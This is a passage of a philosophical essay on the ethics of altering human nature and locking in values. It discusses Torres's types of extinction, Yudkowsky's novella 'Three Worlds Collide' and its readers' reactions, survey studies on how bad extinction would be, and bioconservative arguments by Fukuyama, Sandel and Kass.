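# Whether Altering Human Nature Matters Morally, and What Follows for Locking In Values

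## Human nature, value lock-in and the futures being compared

Philosophers who work on the ethics of altering human nature ask whether it would be good, bad or neutral for human beings to become, or be replaced by, creatures very unlike themselves. They usually have in mind gene editing, drugs that act on mood, implants that link brains to computers, and the copying of minds into machines (uploading). Some of these exist and some may never work. A related question is whether people alive now should try to settle the values by which later generations live. The two questions are easy to confuse, and much of the disagreement looks different once they are separated.

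Suppose history can go one of three ways. In a truncated future, humanity's history ends early and no successors follow. In a continued future, people much like us go on living lives much like ours, perhaps with better medicine. In a transformed future, history goes on, but with beings whose nature or values differ deeply from ours. Many of those beings would be posthumans, beings who are descended from humans or made by them and whose capacities or motives lie far outside the present human range. A successor is a being that takes humanity's place rather than only living alongside it.

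Most people would prefer a decent continued future to a truncated one, but they disagree about where to rank the transformed future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has written that a change large enough to put our descendants outside our species might be very desirable, depending on what they became. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns quotes that passage in *‘Humanity’* and disagrees, holding that it is no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to go extinct.

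### Three things people call human nature

In its plainest sense, human nature is the set of traits typical of human beings, including their emotions, limits and ways of valuing. Examples are grief, jealousy, the need for sleep and a lifespan of some eighty years. Philosophers of biology disagree about how to define this set. *Human Nature*, in Cambridge University Press's Philosophy of Biology series, contrasts a "trait bin" view, on which human nature is whatever traits all or most humans share, with a "trait cluster" view, on which it lies in how traits appear within and across human lives. The difference affects what counts as altering human nature. If scientists stretched childhood to forty years, they might not add or remove any shared trait, but they would plainly have changed the pattern of a human life.

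Some writers use "human nature" in a stronger sense, to mean an essence, the feature or features that make a creature human and perhaps also have moral authority over how humans should live. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature* traces this idea to a "traditional package" of claims with roots in Aristotle, and finds that evolutionary biology seriously challenges it. Big Questions Online's *Is There Such a Thing as 'Human Nature'?* gives the usual objection, that species change over time, so no fixed set of traits can determine what belongs to a species. The best-known version of this attack comes from the philosopher of biology David Hull. Machery (2008) replied to Hull that many of the charges against the notion of human nature are unwarranted, though some may be fair.

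In a third use, "human nature" means the capacities by which people value things, such as caring about something, weighing reasons, feeling regret and seeing that one way of life is better than another. The philosopher Johann Frick, whom Finneron-Burns quotes, thinks humanity is special because of similar capacities, including rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons and a sense of history. Humans typically have these capacities, so they also belong among the typical traits, but the description doesn't rule out other creatures having them.

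Two of Finneron-Burns's thought experiments separate human capacities from the human species. In one, the Stupid Virus, a worldwide infection removes people's ability to reason. Everyone is still a member of *Homo sapiens*, but most of the capacities are gone, and nobody can use complex language, make art or do science. In the other, all humans upload their minds to machines, which go on thinking, feeling and making discoveries after the last human body is gone.

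So a claim about one of the three tells us little about the other two. If the evolutionary objection succeeds, for example, there is no human essence, but grief and parental love are as real as before, and a person may want to keep them without thinking that they define what it is to be human. The fact that a trait is typical also doesn't show that it deserves protection. Buchanan, in *Human nature and enhancement*, argues that human nature contains bad characteristics as well as good ones, and that altering or even destroying it is not wrong in itself. Groll and Lott, in *Is there a role for 'human nature' in debates about human enhancement?*, reject what they call the "Inert View", that nothing about what we should do or value follows from the mere fact that a trait is part of our nature. But even they need an argument that a typical trait is worth keeping, beyond calling it part of our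 nature.

The inference from changed traits to lost judgement is no more secure. Buchanan holds that people could alter human nature and still tell good from bad, since they already have a conception of the good and use it to criticise human nature. This seems right for many alterations. A person who will live to three hundred can presumably still tell kindness from cruelty. It is less reassuring when the alteration targets sympathy or regret, because people may rely on those traits to judge the change. Buchanan claims only that people need not lose their judgement, which leaves open the possibility that they would.

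It helps to reserve "human nature" for the typical traits, which nearly everyone agrees exist, and to say "essence" or "valuing capacities" when those are meant.

### Lock-in, drift and reflective endorsement

Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values guides the future for a very long time and can hardly be changed. For example, a school's founder might write into the deed that pupils must attend chapel every morning and that no trustee may ever amend the clause. A century later, pupils still have to attend, though neither the teachers nor the parents want the rule. Debates about the long-term future concern lock-in across a whole civilisation, however it is enforced. Locked-in values can be good or bad. The founder might instead have required the school to take in poor children free of charge.

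Value drift is change in values that comes from competition, chance or circumstance rather than good reasons. For example, the editors of a local newspaper might set out to report on the town council. Crime stories sell better, and the rival paper prints more of them. After fifteen years the editors sincerely believe that crime is what counts as news, although nobody has persuaded them of this by argument.

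Much moral change happens for reasons rather than by drift. Someone might stop believing that women should not vote because he has noticed that every argument for the belief is bad. Many historical cases involve both reasons and drift. Calling a change drift describes its cause and leaves open whether the result is better or worse. A society might give up serfdom mainly because its new factories need workers who can move, and end up with a better view of human freedom than its arguments at the time supported.

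Reflective endorsement is the approval a person would give after learning the facts and thinking the matter through. A patient might refuse an operation because the word "anaesthetic" frightens him. If he would agree to it after the surgeon explained the risks and he thought about it for a week, he reflectively endorses the operation even while he is refusing it. People also agree to things they would reject if they saw them more clearly. The idea is therefore useful for sorting changes of value, but it is hard to apply because it depends on what someone would think in conditions that may never occur.

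### Changing the creature and changing its values

Whether human nature changes and whether values change are separate questions, so there are four possible combinations of answers.

| | Values fixed | Values changing |
|---|---|---|
| **Nature fixed** | People like us live under one moral code that no later generation can revise | History so far: much the same bodies and emotions, with very different moralities |
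| **Nature altered** | Designed descendants with permanent values | Posthumans who go on arguing, learning and drifting |

History so far sits at the top right. Over the last few centuries people have changed their minds about slavery, religious tolerance and the standing of women, though their emotional makeup is roughly the same as their ancestors'. A world government of unaltered humans that permanently enforces a single orthodoxy would sit at the top left. Its subjects would still fall in love, bury their parents and grow old, so a person who cared only about conserving human nature would find nothing missing, while someone who hopes for moral progress would find it intolerable.

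The bottom-left cell is the future C. S. Lewis feared, in which one generation designs all later ones. In the bottom-right cell, altered beings keep revising what they care about. This might go very well, but a long series of small steps, each welcomed by the people who take it, might also end with beings whom the first generation would disown. A truncated future has no cell because nobody is left in it to have a nature or values.

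Preserving human nature and locking in values are different acts, and a society can do either without the other. It could forbid all changes to the DNA that children inherit while leaving every other moral and political question open to debate and elections. Or it could engineer descendants who cannot stop revering its present constitution.

Some of the best-known remarks against preservation are about whether human nature should change (the rows of the table), not whether values should be fixed (the columns). The philosopher Émile Torres's *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (2023) quotes Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, a book on threats to humanity's future, as warning that "forever preserving humanity as it is now may also squander our legacy". It also quotes Bostrom's suggestion that permanently ruling out any deep change in human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe,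 meaning a permanent loss of most of what humanity could achieve. Both men object to ruling out change forever, but neither is demanding in these remarks that everyone change.

The two questions partly overlap. A ban on altering human nature expresses a value, and a ban meant to be permanent locks in at least that value. Leaving human nature alone would not keep it fixed, either. Torres (2023) notes in an *Aeon* essay that Darwinian evolution alone will turn us into a different species within a million years. Anyone who wants what the top row describes to last indefinitely therefore has to plan for maintaining human nature, and for people continuing to want to maintain it.

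Ways of valuing are also part of human nature as defined above, so the rows and columns are not independent. Partiality towards one's own children is a way of valuing and a typical human trait. The belief that the eldest son should inherit the farm is a particular value, and people have dropped it without becoming any less partial to their children. But if engineers removed that partiality, many particular values would go with it. Other alterations, such as better eyesight, would surely leave values unchanged.

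### Which of these futures would count as extinction

People who rank the transformed future close to the truncated one sometimes say that the transformed future would be human extinction by another route. Whether they are right depends on what "human" and "extinction" mean. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, starts from a minimal definition, on which human extinction has occurred if there were instances of humanity at one time and there are none at some later time. The answer then depends on what counts as an instance. On a narrow definition, only *Homo sapiens* does. Bostrom's far broader definition, "Earth-originating intelligent life", has the odd result that humanity would survive even if a superintelligent machine killed every person, because the machine is intelligent and comes from Earth. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human"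 for our species and for any descendants with at least comparable moral status, biological or not.

Two people who both say they oppose human extinction can want opposite things. One may want our species to last, while the other may favour replacing it with a species they think superior, as Torres (2025) points out in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*.

Torres counts at least six types of extinction, of which four matter here:

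- Terminal extinction: *Homo sapiens* disappears entirely and for ever.
- Phyletic extinction: *Homo sapiens* turns into a new, posthuman species.
- Final extinction: *Homo sapiens* disappears for ever and leaves no successors.
- Normative extinction: we leave successors, but they lack some attribute that they ought to have.

Torres has not used these labels consistently. In a comment on Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, a post announcing a survey of philosophers, Torres defined "terminal" extinction to include the absence of successors, which makes it the same as "final" extinction above. The list takes its definition of phyletic extinction from that comment and the rest from the 2023 essay on AI. These definitions give the following results for a range of futures.

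| Future | Terminal | Phyletic | Final | Normative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies and nothing follows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| People edit their genes until none of the old species remains | Yes | Yes | No | Depends on what the new species lacks |
| Conscious machines replace humans | Yes | No | No | Depends on what the machines lack |
| An AI kills everyone in order to make paperclips | Yes | No | No | Yes |
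| Altered and unaltered people live side by side | No | No | No | No |
| Humans keep their biology and come to hold values deeply unlike ours | No | No | No | No |
| The Stupid Virus | No | No | No | No |

No transformed future is a final extinction, because somebody or something always carries on, and some are not extinctions of any kind. The bottom row shows a gap in the scheme. Normative extinction requires successors, so a catastrophe such as the virus, which ruins the valuing capacities of *Homo sapiens* but leaves the species in place, falls outside all four kinds. Finneron-Burns would say that humanity had ended, because she defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, and the virus takes away reason.

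Much of the dispute over transformed futures concerns the words "depends on what the new species lacks". Torres illustrates normative extinction with successors that behave exactly as we do, write poems and go to bars, but have no conscious experience. Many of the futurists whom Torres criticises would regard such a world as being as worthless as one with no successors at all. But the missing attribute need not be consciousness, because the definition covers whatever a given person thinks successors ought to have. Someone who believes that a life without grief or ageing is hardly worth having could count a planet of happy immortals as a normative extinction, while a critic who asks only that successors be conscious and happy would see nothing wrong with it.

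Torres drew these distinctions partly to accuse many prominent people who warn about human extinction of not much minding whether *Homo sapiens* survives. The evidence is uneven. It is clear for the roboticist Hans Moravec, who cheerfully predicted that humans had no more than a century left and suggested ways to hasten the end, and for the philosopher Derek Shiller, who has argued that we should engineer our own extinction to make room for artificial creatures with better lives. The quotations from Ord and Bostrom show only that both would accept or welcome a posthuman future, which is compatible with wanting unaltered humans to live in it.

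None of the four labels covers how a future comes about. For that, Torres separately distinguishes Going Extinct (the process) from Being Extinct (the condition afterwards). If everyone freely decided not to have children, our species would be gone in about a century without anyone dying early. Phyletic extinction could be gentler still, with each generation raising children slightly more altered than itself. With some qualifications, Torres holds an "equivalence view", on which extinction is bad only to the extent that the process is bad. Taken strictly, that view gives no reason to object to a slow and voluntary change into another species. Yet in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, Torres sides with those who oppose any posthuman replacement of our species within the next few centuries or millennia. The two positions are consistent if Torres expects that a replacement in that period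 would be neither slow nor voluntary, and in the Truthdig essay Torres stresses that enthusiasts for machine successors could accept a takeover against humanity's will, even a violent one. Anyone who also objects to a slow and voluntary change has to find something bad in the loss of our species itself.

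## How readers and survey respondents judge ended and altered futures

Many people feel that something would be lost if happy strangers took our place, but it is hard to tell how strong the feeling is or what exactly it is about. In *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), a science-fiction novella by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, the characters must either let aliens alter all of humanity or kill billions of people to prevent it. He serialized it on a blog, where readers argued at length over which choice was right. Psychologists have also asked the public how bad extinction would be, though their results bear on altered futures only indirectly.

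### The aliens' proposal and the two endings

A human spaceship meets two alien species. The Babyeaters eat most of their own children, who are conscious and take days to die in their parents' stomachs. The humans are horrified and want to stop it. The Superhappies, who are far ahead of both other species in technology, rid themselves of pain long ago. They are horrified that the humans could have done the same and chose not to.

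The Superhappies propose that all three species change. Humans would give up bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles, and take on a weakened version of the Babyeaters' values, bearing extra infants and eating most of them shortly before they became conscious. In exchange, the Superhappies would adopt the same practice and some human tastes. They would want pleasure from more complex sources, provided that their total pleasure did not fall much. They would also learn to make art that humans enjoy and acquire a sense of humour, though they would still refuse to lie. They add a gift that their translation software cannot put into words. They believe it would enhance what humans call love, and it would let the species have sex with each other. The Babyeaters would give up the same three kinds of suffering and go on eating their young, but the young would not become self-aware until after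 the hunt.

Nobody on the human ship thinks the Superhappies will accept a refusal. The ship's engineer has discovered that a ship's drive can make a star explode, which closes the routes through space that pass by it. The officers are ready to blow up the star where the species met, which would kill them but keep the Superhappies from reaching the rest of humanity. Then Akon, who commands the ship, points out that this would also keep the Superhappies from reaching the Babyeaters' children, and he accepts the Superhappies' proposal.

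Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In the "Normal Ending", the ship goes home and humanity submits. A quarter of the crew kill themselves when they learn the terms, and Akon suspects the proportion on Earth is higher. Many parents also kill their children. The Superhappies arrive in ships they have redesigned to please human and Babyeater eyes. Akon pinches himself hard to feel pain once more, and cries for the last time.

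In the "True Ending" the ship's Confessor, an officer who watches over the crew's sanity, knocks Akon out before the ship leaves. The crew fly back to Huygens, the human colony of fifteen billion people between the meeting place and Earth, and destroy its star. They give the colony three hours and forty-one minutes' warning, too little to evacuate even a tenth of its children, and die along with those who are left. The pilot's last message to the human species is "To live, and occasionally be unhappy!" The rest of humanity survives, unaltered and out of the Superhappies' reach. The Superhappies can still get to the Babyeaters and stop them from eating conscious children.

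Refusal therefore kills close to fifteen billion people in one human system, but the rest of humanity survives. Neither ending cuts humanity's future short. A reader who prefers the True Ending thinks that altering everybody is worse than killing nearly everyone in one place, but need not think it as bad as extinction. A reader who prefers the Normal Ending need not think the alteration good, or even harmless. The crew are also partly responsible for the number of deaths. With eight hours, ships from Earth could have evacuated the planet, but the crew do not wait because the Superhappies might arrive first. One reader thought they had picked nearly the worst moment, since they ran a serious risk of being caught and still saved few people.

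The humans the crew save already have values quite different from ours. People in Yudkowsky's future have legalised rape and find the old prohibition quaint. The Confessor, who is about five hundred years old, recalls that his generation thought the future had gone wrong and came close to overthrowing the government. So the crew protect human emotions, including the painful ones, but human values have already changed a lot and may keep changing. A reader who cares mainly about present-day values has less reason to side with the crew than the pilot's message suggests.

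### How readers divided

All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, a page on a storytelling wiki, calls a preference for the Normal Ending one of the most common reactions to the story. This is an impression rather than a count, but many commenters on the original instalments said they would have taken the deal, and many others were appalled by it. Yudkowsky seems to have favoured refusal. In the comments he described the Superhappies as being as nice as aliens could be while remaining "irrevocably opposed to human values", and observed that some of his readers agreed with them. The label "True Ending" is weaker evidence of his view, because he had promised to use it only if a reader thought of that ending in time.

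The most obvious reason to accept the Superhappies' change is that refusing it kills fifteen billion people. One commenter would have turned the change down as a gift, but could not prefer fifteen billion deaths to it. Another reader questioned the arithmetic, pointing out that Yudkowsky never says how many humans exist. If a quarter of all humans killed themselves, as a quarter of the crew did, accepting would lead to more deaths than refusing in any population above about sixty billion.

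The people who kill themselves are afraid of becoming someone else, but Akon cannot see how death is the smaller change, since it turns every part of a person into nothing. By the same reasoning, someone who objects to a transformed future because too much of us would be gone has to explain why a truncated future, in which all of it is gone, is not worse. They could answer that a family might rather close its restaurant than see a chain put the family's name on bad food. But this answer only works if the altered beings would be degraded, and not merely different, which is what is in dispute.

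The Superhappies argue that human adults may have theories about why pain is worth keeping, but a child with a broken finger only wants it to stop. In Yudkowsky's future, doctors still numb the finger only partly. The crew want to rescue the Babyeaters' children from their parents' values for much the same reason. In the True Ending, the crew kill billions of people to stop the Superhappies from altering humanity, then leave them free to alter the Babyeaters. One reader called this a massive failure of humanity's morals. I think it's too quick to call it hypocrisy, because dying for days in a parent's stomach is so much worse than a sore finger that a person can consistently intervene in one case and not the other.

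 That difference does not explain why the Babyeaters should lose embarrassment and romantic troubles as well, which the proposal also demands of them.

Many people recoil from a life without suffering because they picture a "wirehead", someone who does nothing but stimulate the pleasure circuits of the brain. According to All The Tropes, the usual reasons for pitying a wirehead do not apply to the Superhappies, who have friends, create new things and explore the universe. Some readers were also untroubled by eating infants, since the infants would never have been conscious and altered humans would feel no disgust. A few suspected that people want to stay as they are only because of status quo bias, an undue preference for whatever already exists. Bostrom and Ord designed their "reversal test" to detect this bias.

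Those who favoured refusal often objected to how the change would come about. The Superhappies hold all the power, and they overruled the Babyeaters when they refused. Humans would give up things they regard as central to who they are and get jokes and prettier spaceships in return. One commenter warned that if humanity compromised with every stronger species it met, everyone's values would eventually dissolve. Another doubted that the end state was very bad and objected more to its arriving suddenly and from outside. These are good reasons to resist conquest, but they are weak objections to people choosing the same changes for themselves over several centuries.

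Other readers objected to the change itself. One said he would consider it murder if somebody forced him through a procedure that made him a completely different person, even with no ill effects. Another asked whether he would also consider it a birth. The reply is fair, because a murder leaves nobody to enjoy anything, while this procedure would leave someone who could. The comparison to murder also depends on the change being enormous, and the Superhappies' list of changes for humans is fairly short.

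### Whether suffering can be taken out on its own

Several readers doubted that the list of changes could stay short. One argued that it is hard to alter one human characteristic without changing the whole person, and that removing pain might remove the basis of moral action and cooperation. Another would accept the deal only if losing pain did not wreck other parts of human development. Akon assures his officers that humans will still have art, stories and love, but nobody on the ship can check this.

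Yudkowsky dramatises the worry in a scene after the crew have destroyed Huygens, the engineer's home planet. The engineer is in anguish, but when a colleague suggests that he let the Confessor put him to sleep, he refuses, saying that if hurting were so great a crime, the Superhappies would be right. The pilot adds that it would be worse not to hurt. Most people would agree with the pilot, because a man who felt nothing after killing fifteen billion people would seem not to understand what he had done.

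The Superhappies, who feel other people's pain themselves, reply that if they ever met a species they could not repair, they would replace this painful sympathy with a painless urge to help. If that works, the useful part of compassion survives without the suffering. This kind of replacement seems most plausible for bodily pain, where a painless warning might protect a hand from a hot stove just as well, provided that people could not ignore it. It is harder to imagine for romantic trouble. One reader who was inclined to accept suggested removing the capacity to fall out of love, along with the preference for monogamy. That might well prevent heartbreak, but it would also change what it is to love someone, as the sceptics predicted.

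So the objection shows that some of the changes would spread further than the Superhappies' list suggests, but not that the result would be bad. That conclusion requires a further claim, such as that suffering is part of a properly human life.

### Experiments on how bad extinction would be

The story ties alteration to conquest, haste and mass death, so we can't tell from a reader's choice of ending which of these moved them. Experiments can change one feature at a time, and the best-known ones on this subject start from a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. The Future of Life Institute's *The psychology of existential risk* (2019) lists his three outcomes as peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the step from 99% to 100% was worse than the step from peace to 99%, and he expected most people to disagree.

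Simple arithmetic shows why he thought so. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) used a catastrophe that kills 80% of people instead of 99%, to make humanity's recovery more believable. Suppose that N people are alive, that F more will live later if humanity survives, and that every lost life counts equally. Going from no catastrophe to 80% deaths loses 0.8N lives. Going from 80% to 100% loses the remaining 0.2N and all of F. The second step is worse whenever F is greater than 0.6N, which is about five billion future people for a population of eight billion. The paper cites Bostrom's conservative estimate of at least 10^16 future people.

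The weak point is the assumption that someone never coming to exist is a loss in the same way as someone dying. When the researchers asked 183 Americans whether a happy person coming into existence makes the world better, the average answer was 4.45 on a seven-point scale, close to neutral. Still, 78% of them called human extinction bad, and they felt strongly that it should be prevented.

The main experiments tested Parfit's prediction on members of the British and US public and on Oxford students. Together with the first survey of Americans, these samples included 2,507 people. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the step from no deaths to 80% or the step from 80% to 100% was worse. The researchers counted those who chose the second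 step as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

Different groups read different versions. One version replaced humans with zebras, and in another the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third added a reminder that humanity could have a long future if it did not go extinct. A fourth, the "utopia" version, said that any survivors would recover and that humanity would live for a very long time in a world better than today's in every conceivable way. The researchers also gave the plain and utopia versions to 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The table gives the share in each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

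| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right that most people do not find extinction uniquely bad, at least when they read the plain version. Schubert and colleagues think participants focused on the victims, and a catastrophe that kills 80% of people has nearly as many victims as one that kills everyone. The zebra and sterility versions fit this explanation because both draw less attention to people being killed, although the sterility effect was not statistically significant in the US sample. Even when nobody died, more than half of those who answered did not find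 extinction uniquely bad.

The percentages leave out everyone who gave a different ranking, including about a third of the Oxford students who read the plain version. Some may have misread the task, but others may really believe that an empty world is better than a ruined one. The researchers did not ask these respondents the second question.

### Why a very good future changed the answers

Both the reminder and the utopia version made people think about the long term, but people given the utopia version also read that it would be wonderful. In Britain the reminder raised the share from 23% to 50%, and the utopia version raised it to 77%, so Schubert and colleagues conclude that both the length and the quality of the future matter to people. In the earlier survey, too, people who expected a better future thought extinction was worse.

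This is probably right, but the utopia version also differed from the reminder in other ways. It made recovery from a catastrophe certain, whereas the reminder said only that humanity might recover and could have a long future. The utopia version's description of extinction also mentioned that all human knowledge and culture would be lost forever, which the reminder did not. Some of the last rise may therefore come from certainty or from sorrow over that loss, but the design does not show how much.

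The utopia also bears on altered futures, because nobody in it feels depression or sadness. This is close to what the Superhappies offer, and most participants treated the loss of such a future as a very great loss. Their answers don't show that the public would welcome a humanity without sorrow. The researchers repeatedly called the inhabitants "humanity" and "people", and did not say whether sadness had vanished because life had improved or because somebody had altered human brains. Participants also compared this future with extinction, not with an equally long future in which people still grieve. Someone could regard the absence of sadness as a real loss and still much prefer the utopia to nothing.

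None of the versions varied how human the survivors were. An experiment could test whether this matters by changing who lives in the future while keeping its length and happiness the same. One group might read about people like us, another about descendants who cannot feel grief, and a third about conscious machines that have replaced us. Each group would compare its future with one in which nobody is left. Half of each group might also read that people had freely chosen the change. Researchers could then distinguish dislike of alteration from dislike of being forced, which they cannot do with the story.

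Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2024), in *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, ran five studies with 2,147 people in the US and China. Participants thought preventing extinction deserved far more resources than it gets. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but thought it would have to be around 30% before prevention became the highest priority. Participants saw preventing extinction as one important issue among several, and arguments did little to change how important they thought it was compared with the others.

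That last result is compatible with the large effects of the utopia version, because Schubert and colleagues changed the facts of an imaginary case, while Coleman and colleagues used arguments to try to change how people rank real problems. A person can agree that losing a paradise would be dreadful and still want the government to spend its next billion on hospitals. We can't infer from either result where that person would rank a future of happy posthumans.

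### How much weight such intuitions deserve

Schubert and colleagues warn against treating the answers people gave without a reminder about the long term as their considered views, since many participants apparently had not thought about the long term until it was mentioned. Participants who did better on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, so the answers given after the reminder are somewhat more likely to match what people would endorse on reflection. The utopia answers, however, depend on a guarantee of a utopian future, which nobody can give. The Americans in the first survey expected that if humanity survived, its future would be only about as good as the present.

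The people who work on or care most about existential risk are nearly unanimous, but their agreement is not an expert verdict either. They may have thought harder than other people, or the intuition may have drawn them to the cause. The readers of *Three Worlds Collide* were also an unusual group, and those who commented were self-selected.

One commenter objected that a good fiction writer can push readers towards a moral view by choosing which dilemmas they meet and in what order, and preferred to trust explicit argument. Another noticed that he agreed with Yudkowsky more after reading the story and took this as a sign of manipulation. They have a point, but readers can also test their reactions by changing details of the story. One proposed that the Superhappies switch pain off by default and let anybody who wanted it switch it back on. Readers who hated the original deal but accept this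 one were objecting mainly to force. Those who still recoil, even if everyone freely leaves pain off, have an intuition about the alteration itself, which deserves more attention than a first reaction to the whole story.

Even an intuition that passes this test comes from people who have never lived as such beings. Akon tells his officers that he has gone entire hours without pain and that it was not that bad, and hardly anyone has more experience of it than that. Asking the altered people would not settle the matter, because the alteration would also change their standards. In the Normal Ending, Akon expects that the survivors will come to regret the children their parents killed, and also not having eaten the bodies.

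## The view that human nature limits what may be changed

The idea that suffering and other limits belong to a properly human life has serious defenders in philosophy, politics and the Catholic Church. These defenders, whom opponents call bioconservatives, usually argue against transhumanists, who want people to be free to use technology to exceed their present biological limits. Almost no bioconservatives object to vaccines or artificial hips. But they hold that some human traits mark a boundary, and that crossing it would be wrong, or at least very dangerous, even if everyone who crossed it were pleased with the result.

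Their usual illustration is Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), in which the state breeds people in castes and a drug keeps them content. They are never lonely or depressed, but they also don't read Shakespeare or have families. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), quotes the bioethicist Leon Kass, who calls such people "happy slaves with a slavish happiness" and adds that they would not care about their condition even if they understood it. Someone who judges lives only by how pleasant they feel has trouble saying what is wrong with Huxley's world. Fukuyama argues that it is wrong because its rulers have altered human nature, which he regards as one of the sources of our values.

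### Equal rights and a shared nature

Fukuyama wants a case that people can accept without being religious. He models it on Aristotle, who also worked out what is right and good for people from their natural desires and purposes. The best-known part concerns rights. Fukuyama (2004), in *Transhumanism*, a short magazine essay, gives the core of it. With a step from his earlier work, it runs roughly as follows:

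1. All people have equal rights because they share a human essence, next to which differences in skin colour, beauty and intelligence are small.
2. People have come to believe in this essence because human beings really are much alike.
3. Genetic enhancement would make some human beings very different from others.
4. Therefore enhancement threatens the basis of equal rights.

When Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1776 that all men are created equal, women and black Americans had no political rights, because most people with power thought these groups lacked the intelligence or temperament to exercise them. In a talk about his book, Fukuyama describes the later spread of rights as partly a discovery that these beliefs were false. Near the end of his life, Jefferson wrote that most of mankind had not been born with saddles on their backs, nor a favoured few "booted and spurred" to ride them. Fukuyama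 fears that biotechnology could produce some people born to rule and others born to be ruled. Rich parents would probably buy enhancements first, and so make their children's social advantages genetic. After a few generations, money and schooling would no longer be the only differences between rich and poor.

Bostrom (2004), in an essay also called *Transhumanism*, replies that nobody needs a human essence to have rights. If a visitor from space were conscious and could act morally, we would surely not refuse her moral standing because she wasn't human. If Fukuyama's essence is something broad, such as the capacity for moral agency, longer lives and better memories do not remove it, and if it is something narrower, people who lose it should still have rights. Democracies already treat people of very unequal ability as equal under the law, and Bostrom sees no reason why they could not do the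 same for enhanced people. He defends the dignity of enhanced people at more length elsewhere.

Bostrom seems right about what enhanced and ordinary people would deserve. But Fukuyama is also predicting how they would treat each other, and that prediction is harder to dismiss. Equal laws last only while enough people believe in them, and nobody knows whether people would keep believing in them if some thought ten times as fast as others. It is encouraging that democracies do not weight votes by intelligence, although humans give few rights to animals that can plainly suffer.

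Fukuyama's argument also has an internal problem. If equal rights depended on measured similarity, a finding that some group was less intelligent would have been a reason to deny it the vote, which he clearly does not believe. If he replies that the shared essence matters far more than differences in intelligence, it is hard to see why increasing intelligence should destroy equality, unless the increase were enormous.

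He has another political argument, which doesn't require human nature to be good. Revolutionary governments, he says, tried to make people care about the whole species or an abstract cause as much as their own kin. They did terrible harm and failed, because people are not like that. Their tools, such as labour camps and propaganda, were crude. A government that understood the brain well enough to alter it might succeed. On this view, even our selfishness protects us, because it limits how far any regime can change us.

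Protecting human nature may also preserve traits that work against a liberal state. Fukuyama says in *Bringing Human Nature Back In* that rule by friends and family comes naturally to people, while awarding offices on merit does not. If so, somewhat more impartial people might make better citizens of the liberal state he wants to defend. He would ask who gets to decide on such a change, since it would bind the descendants of everyone it affected. That is a good reason not to give governments this power, but it applies less clearly to adults who alter only themselves.

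### What mastery over human traits might destroy

Kass and the philosopher Michael Sandel would remain uneasy even if everyone received the same enhancements. They think the wish to control human traits is itself a danger to good things in human life. Their shared argument is roughly this:

1. Humility, acceptance of other people and similar goods depend on our recognising that much of what we are is not our own doing.
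2. People who could choose their own traits and their children's would gradually stop recognising this.
3. Therefore a general practice of designing human traits would destroy or badly weaken these goods.

Sandel (2004), in *The Case Against Perfection*, welcomes the prospect of treating genetic disease but is uneasy about people using the same knowledge to choose a child's height or sex, or to make themselves "better than well". If enhancement made the self-made man a reality, Sandel argues, people would find it hard to see their talents as gifts for which they are indebted, rather than as achievements for which they are responsible. He expects this to change humility, responsibility and solidarity.

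Parenthood shows what he means by humility. Parents care how their children turn out but cannot choose the children they get, so they learn to live with what they did not plan. If they could choose, they would be responsible for the choice, and a son who hated being short could blame them for not making him taller. Choosing children's traits might also weaken solidarity, because successful people have more reason to share what they earn if they think their abilities were partly luck.

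Sandel also gives a religious reason, that people who think their powers are wholly their own doing confuse their role with God's, but he doesn't think his argument needs it. According to a review in Commonweal, he thinks people can acknowledge life as a gift without believing in a giver. An atheist can speak of a violinist's gift and mean only that the talent goes beyond anything the violinist controls. This sense of "gift" seems enough to support humility, but it fits less well with indebtedness, because it's unclear whom an atheist would owe.

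Kass is more concerned with medicine, which he fears will turn from healing people into manufacturing them. He has argued for a ban on human cloning, and he thinks an immortal life would not be a human life. Fukuyama has come to say something similar about limits in general. He writes that coming to terms with limits is part of human experience, and that they link people in communities. For example, neighbours who bring food to a sick man and sit with him may become his friends, and they would have less reason to visit him if he could never fall ill.

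The obvious objection is that cystic fibrosis is given to people just as much as musical talent is. Sandel accepts that doctors should treat disease, so the fact that something is given can't be enough to protect it. He has to rely on a distinction between healing and perfecting, which is unclear in some cases. Fukuyama's own example is Ritalin, a drug for children who cannot concentrate. Some of them could not function without it, while others are merely restless and might do as well with more interesting lessons. The distinction can still be useful, because it clearly separates curing cystic fibrosis from choosing to have a taller child.

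Designed children are also unlikely to think of themselves as self-made. A girl whose parents paid for her perfect pitch did no more to earn it than a girl who inherited it, and has just as much reason to be modest. (Jürgen Habermas worries instead that she could not see herself as the author of her own life.) Sandel's argument therefore applies better to parents who choose traits and adults who alter themselves than to the children.

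Even those parents and adults would still have plenty to accept. A family whose children are all immune to malaria still has to cope with car accidents, bad marriages and children who disagree with their parents. Sandel gives people a reason not to want control over everything, but much less of a reason to refuse any particular improvement.

### Limits and grace in Catholic teaching

The fullest recent religious argument is in *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026), an encyclical, or formal letter of papal teaching, about protecting the human person in the age of artificial intelligence. Its passages on altering humanity concern two movements. Transhumanists want to use medicine, devices and algorithms to increase human capabilities. More radical posthumanists go further and hope to merge human beings with machines and the environment, so that humanity surpasses itself in a new stage of evolution.

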